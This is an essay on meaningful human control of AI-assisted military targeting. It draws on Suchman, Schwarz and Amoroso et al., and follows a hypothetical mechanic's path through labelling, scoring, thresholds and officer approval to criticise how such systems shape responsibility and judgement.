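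Whether a weapon is autonomous, then, depends on the people and procedures around it as well as on the weapon itself. Of two crews with identical missiles, one that has watched the road for an hour adds judgement, while one that has a light, a button and a quota adds none. Likewise, an engineer who adds an approval button to an automatic gun changes its parts without adding any capacity to judge a target. In *Meaningful human control and complex human machine assemblages*, Hälterlein and Weber also use this argument against campaigners. They say that supporters of these weapons imagine a machine that acts by itself, while critics imagine an operator who would decide for herself if the rules protected her control.

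The question of control still makes sense. A driver controls her car although she relies on its brakes, the road markings and other drivers, and Suchman herself told the diplomats that meaningful human control was crucial. She proposed that a weapon system becomes autonomous once its design no longer requires human control over selecting and engaging targets, and she defined that control by the possibility of a deliberate judgement about whether the targets are lawful. If "system" includes the operator and her working conditions, Captain Lewis's system would count as autonomous at eight seconds per target, even though nothing fires without her. Few governments would accept this reading, but it would close the loophole that the engineer's button may open in the GGE's text.

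### How a person becomes a target

Suchman, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), accuses the American military of treating accurate missiles as proof that it has chosen the right people to target. A missile can land within a metre of its aim point and still kill someone the attacker had no right to kill. Suchman's title alludes to Donald MacKenzie's history of nuclear missile guidance, in which engineers worked on hitting known installations from thousands of miles away. In the drone strikes after 2001, the harder problem was deciding who was a target, which more accurate missiles do not solve.

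American forces identified many targets through metadata, such as records of who called whom and from where, and through "pattern of life" analysis, which looks for unusual behaviour. Suchman quotes a contractor's presentation that the director of an American intelligence agency had cited with approval in 2013. The contractor reasoned that where friends and enemies look alike, enemies can be recognised by their actions, and that motion is the first sign of activity. Software is good at detecting motion in video, and Suchman suspects that this, more than any knowledge of the people being watched, helps determine what counts as suspicious.

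Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system that American forces used in Iran, began in 2017 by automating the labelling of objects in drone video. Staff first labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories that the Pentagon did not disclose. Suchman asks, for example, what makes a pickup truck an "ISIS pickup truck". She calls such a system an "apparatus of recognition", borrowing from the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad. Its makers have to decide who counts as a militant before it can identify any.

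Suchman's language can obscure the fact that people fight whether or not anyone has classified them. She is most persuasive about borderline cases, such as a clerk, a driver or a fighter's brother, who may be included or excluded depending on how somebody defined the category.

Suchman supports her case with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures on air strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. Of 3,341 people killed, the Bureau identified only 52 as high-value targets, compared with 190 children and 534 civilians. It listed the remaining 2,565, about 77%, as "other", so after a decade of precise strikes, the status of most of the dead had not been publicly established. Because many of these people may have been fighters, the figures do not give an error rate. They also predate Maven, so they cannot support Suchman's prediction that automated analysis "can only" make such operations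 worse.

People can make the same kind of mistake without AI. In 2010 American forces killed 23 unarmed Afghans in Uruzgan province after a network of people in the air and on the ground had sought "positive identification" of a threat. Suchman cites the political theorist Lauren Wilcox, who argues that sharper images are unlikely to prevent such mistakes when viewers already feel that the people on screen are dangerous. Suchman accepts that armed forces identified others as threats in this way long before modern weapons. With software, one decision about a label can affect everyone in a city the same day.

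### One man's path to the screen

In a hypothetical case, an army is fighting an armed group in a city where a mechanic called Karim lives. He repairs generators for anyone who pays, including the group's clinic and offices, and nothing he does makes him a lawful target.

1. Collection: the army records phone metadata but not what people say. It learns that Karim calls 60 people a week, travels at night when the power fails, and has changed his SIM card four times because he buys the cheapest. It learns nothing about generators. The rest of the army will know Karim only by these traces.
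2. Labelling: before the software can learn, intelligence staff have to give it examples of militants. They take them from captured payment records, which list fighters but also cooks, nurses and suppliers. In practice, "militant" now means anyone the group pays.
3. Score: the program learns that people in the payment records tend to phone one another, move at night and change SIM cards. It gives Karim 83 out of 100.
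4. Threshold: a colonel who wants 300 strikes a night has to choose a cut-off. At 90 the program proposes 2,000 people, who would last less than a week, and at 80 it proposes 9,000, enough for a month. The colonel chooses 80. At 90, nobody would have looked at Karim.
5. Queue: the software puts the people whom the air force can strike soonest at the top. Karim's phone has stayed at one address for five hours, so he is number 41. A man with a score of 97 who keeps moving is number 2,300. Karim's position now depends on how easy he is to hit.
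6. Screen: Captain Lewis sees Karim's photograph, address and score, with three reasons: contact with six known militants, movement at night and frequent changes of SIM card. The designers left out his other 54 contacts, the meaning of "militant" and the colonel's reason for choosing 80.
7. Approval: this time Captain Lewis has twenty minutes. She confirms that the phone is Karim's, that the face matches, that the six contacts are real and that he is at home. Everything on the screen is true, so she approves the strike.

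Her approval is only partly nominal, because she would have refused if the phone had turned out to be his daughter's. But she would have approved any supplier or nurse who fitted the label, so she added no judgement about whether such people are lawful targets. Suchman's paper on design describes a similar limit among archaeologists, who classify soil by holding a wet trowelful behind holes in a colour chart. The soil never quite matches, but even the most careful archaeologist has to choose a colour from the chart.

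The label also determines how accurate the software appears. Suppose the 9,000 people include 4,000 fighters, 4,000 civilians whom the group pays and 1,000 people with no connection to it. Staff who check the list using the army's label will count 8,000 correct results and report 89% accuracy. If they counted only fighters, they would report 44%.

An inspector who plants wrong targets in the queue could also miss the fault. If she chooses only people the group has never paid, Captain Lewis might reject every one and get a perfect score. She can use planted targets to catch an officer who approves without looking, but she will not find a bad category this way unless she questions it herself.

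### What the work may do to the officer

Karim's case assumes that Captain Lewis's own moral judgement remains intact. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that working inside a targeting system can weaken that judgement. She rejects the view that technologies are neutral tools. She had written in a 2018 post for the ICRC's blog that a smartphone changes what its owner pays attention to, and what other people expect of her, in ways that a landline never did. A targeting system similarly influences how an officer who works as part of it thinks about killing.

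Schwarz takes her conditions for moral responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A person has to understand herself as a moral agent, know enough to foresee the likely results, and reach the decision by a process that is her own, free from duress or undue influence. Schwarz thinks AI targeting systems undermine these conditions through their effects on cognition, knowledge and time.

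She builds her discussion of cognition on Sharkey's account of automatic reasoning and adds an explanation from Suchman. We infer other people's intentions from their behaviour because we cannot observe their thoughts, and we do the same with a machine whose workings we cannot see. Users come to treat the machine as an expert and themselves as novices.

Schwarz points out that programs handle fixed categories, such as chairs, better than relations such as friendship or enmity. Programs may also rely on features that no person would use, as when one distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Engineers update such software often, and may change it just after an officer has learned where it goes wrong.

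Schwarz adds that a program that recommends an action makes waiting feel like a failure, even when nobody has set a deadline. In *Death by Data*, Fitzgerald (2025) similarly describes turning life into data as "biased towards action", because analysts take past records out of context and use them to pre-empt future threats.

If the army gives Captain Lewis accurate information, good training, an hour for each case and a real right to refuse, she has the main things that Article 36 and Horowitz and Scharre asked for. After a thousand cases, though, she may treat the number 83 as a fact about Karim and wonder only whether tonight is a good time to strike. Schwarz calls this danger "a de-skilling of moral faculties". She thinks killing should always be troubling. An inspector who checks rosters and training records would not notice if it no longer troubled Captain Lewis.

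Some testimony about Lavender fits Schwarz's argument. The Israeli officer B. told journalists that the machine worked coldly and that this made the job easier. But he and his colleagues later criticised their own part in the system, so they had kept the capacity for moral judgement even if they seldom used it on shift. Schwarz relies mostly on philosophy and psychological research. To show a lasting decline in moral capacity, researchers would have to give officers comparable cases when they were new and again after a year, with the software's advice hidden in some of them.

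The effects she describes also seem to depend on working conditions. The program in the wolf example had a deliberate fault, and most participants spotted it once they saw an explanation of the program's choices. The West Point cadets who could check an AI's advice against a guide rarely followed the advice when it was wrong.

Schwarz wants to keep meaningful human control as a legal standard and values it as a guarantee of some human involvement. She warns only against assuming that a state that meets the standard has preserved its officers' moral agency. Wood is far more optimistic about autonomous weapons, but he shares her worry about people handing over their decisions to software, which he calls "will-offloading".

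### Software that sets the pace

Recent work has applied these concerns to decision-support systems. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), who come from law and philosophy rather than STS, also look beyond the moment of approval. They distinguish a shortage of time that the situation imposes from one that an armed force creates for itself.

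Their example of an imposed shortage of time is nuclear early warning, where a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. AI might detect the launch sooner and give leaders more time to think. But a false alarm could start a nuclear war, so officials would have to check the software's conclusion, which could take up all the time the software had saved.

In Gaza, by contrast, the testimony suggests the army created much of the pressure itself. Officers told +972 Magazine that the output of targets had risen from 50 a year to 100 a day. Giving each target the same attention as before would have taken 730 times as many hours of review. One source compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues call the result a "procedural façade of control".

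Like Sharkey, they expect people to overlook missing evidence, which is how Captain Lewis could forget to ask about Karim's other 54 contacts. They add that an officer who wrongly overrides the software may take the blame personally, whereas one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the AI. This is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, and which happens probably depends on who conducts the inquiry.

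Amoroso and colleagues go too far when they treat the officers' unconfirmed 10% error rate for Lavender as fact and infer that Israel broke the law. Their analysis of time pressure is stronger because it applies to any armed force that rewards reviewers for volume.

### Who answers for a configuration

If agency belongs to the whole arrangement, it may seem that nobody in particular killed Karim. The intelligence staff used the best records they had, the engineers built a program that matched them, the colonel chose a number, and Captain Lewis checked everything she could see. This explanation would be convenient for a government facing an inquiry. Some STS writing invites this problem. Actor-network theory, an influential approach in the field, calls for a "generalized symmetry" in how scholars analyse what people and things contribute to social order.

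Suchman replies that people remain responsible for building a configuration even when agency is spread across it. The threshold of 80 contributed to Karim's death, but an inquiry can question only the colonel who chose it. She told the diplomats in 2016 that the key question about any configuration is what conditions it provides for human responsibility and accountability. She and Weber open their chapter with a line from Barad: "We are responsible for the world of which we are a part". Anaesthesia also shows that shared agency and personal responsibility can coexist, since a hospital can put a named anaesthetist in charge even though the patient's life depends on many people and machines.

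Investigators who accepted Suchman's view would have more people to question about Karim. They would ask who took the label from payment records, who approved the cut-off and who decided what the screen would leave out. This is a good answer to the fear that nobody will have to explain anything, but it is less useful for criminal law, because each person did something that looked reasonable at the time.

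An army could reduce this difficulty by assigning duties in advance. For example, it could name an officer to examine each label, and discipline that officer for failing to do so even if no strike had gone wrong. Supporters of the life-cycle view want something similar. On Suchman's account, an army cannot simply add up everyone's share of control, because the people who choose the label limit what everyone after them can notice.

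### What a treaty could say

Diplomats may complain that this research gives them nothing to write, and some of Suchman's recent work supports the complaint. In a 2025 chapter, she calls the demand for meaningful human control vital for limiting automation, but objects that it does not challenge the belief that armed forces can rationally control war. She would extend the idea to democratic control over the decision to go to war. Her example is Katharine Gun, a British intelligence translator who in 2003 leaked an American request for help in spying on UN delegates before the invasion of Iraq. In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, Suchman calls for spending on de-escalation and for eventual demilitarisation. These are serious political aims, but a delegate revising a paragraph on weapons that select targets cannot do much with them.

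Suchman's advice to diplomats in 2016 was easier to turn into law. She told them that the less predictable a human-machine system is, the more opportunity for review and deliberation its designers have to build in. Amoroso and colleagues go further and propose wording for decision-support systems. Under their rule, the people who decide would have to be able to assess whether the software's inferences are true, form considered judgements about its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its advice. Armed forces would meet this requirement through displays that slow down the gravest decisions, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training in scepticism. Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a treaty but doubt that the major powers will agree to one soon, so they suggest military manuals as the second-best option.

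A slower display would not have saved Karim, since Captain Lewis already had twenty minutes. Training in scepticism might have led her to ask what "militant" meant, but she would have needed someone who could answer and the authority to act on the answer. A rule based on Suchman's argument could require armed forces to record how they define each category and who sets each threshold, show both to the approver, and let her suspend a whole category as well as a single name. Outsiders would struggle to verify compliance, because armies keep such definitions secret. But a military lawyer who read the label before the program went into use could have asked why it included nurses. Changing the label then might have spared 4,000 civilians, whom Captain Lewis and her colleagues would otherwise have had to recognise and reject as targets one at a time.
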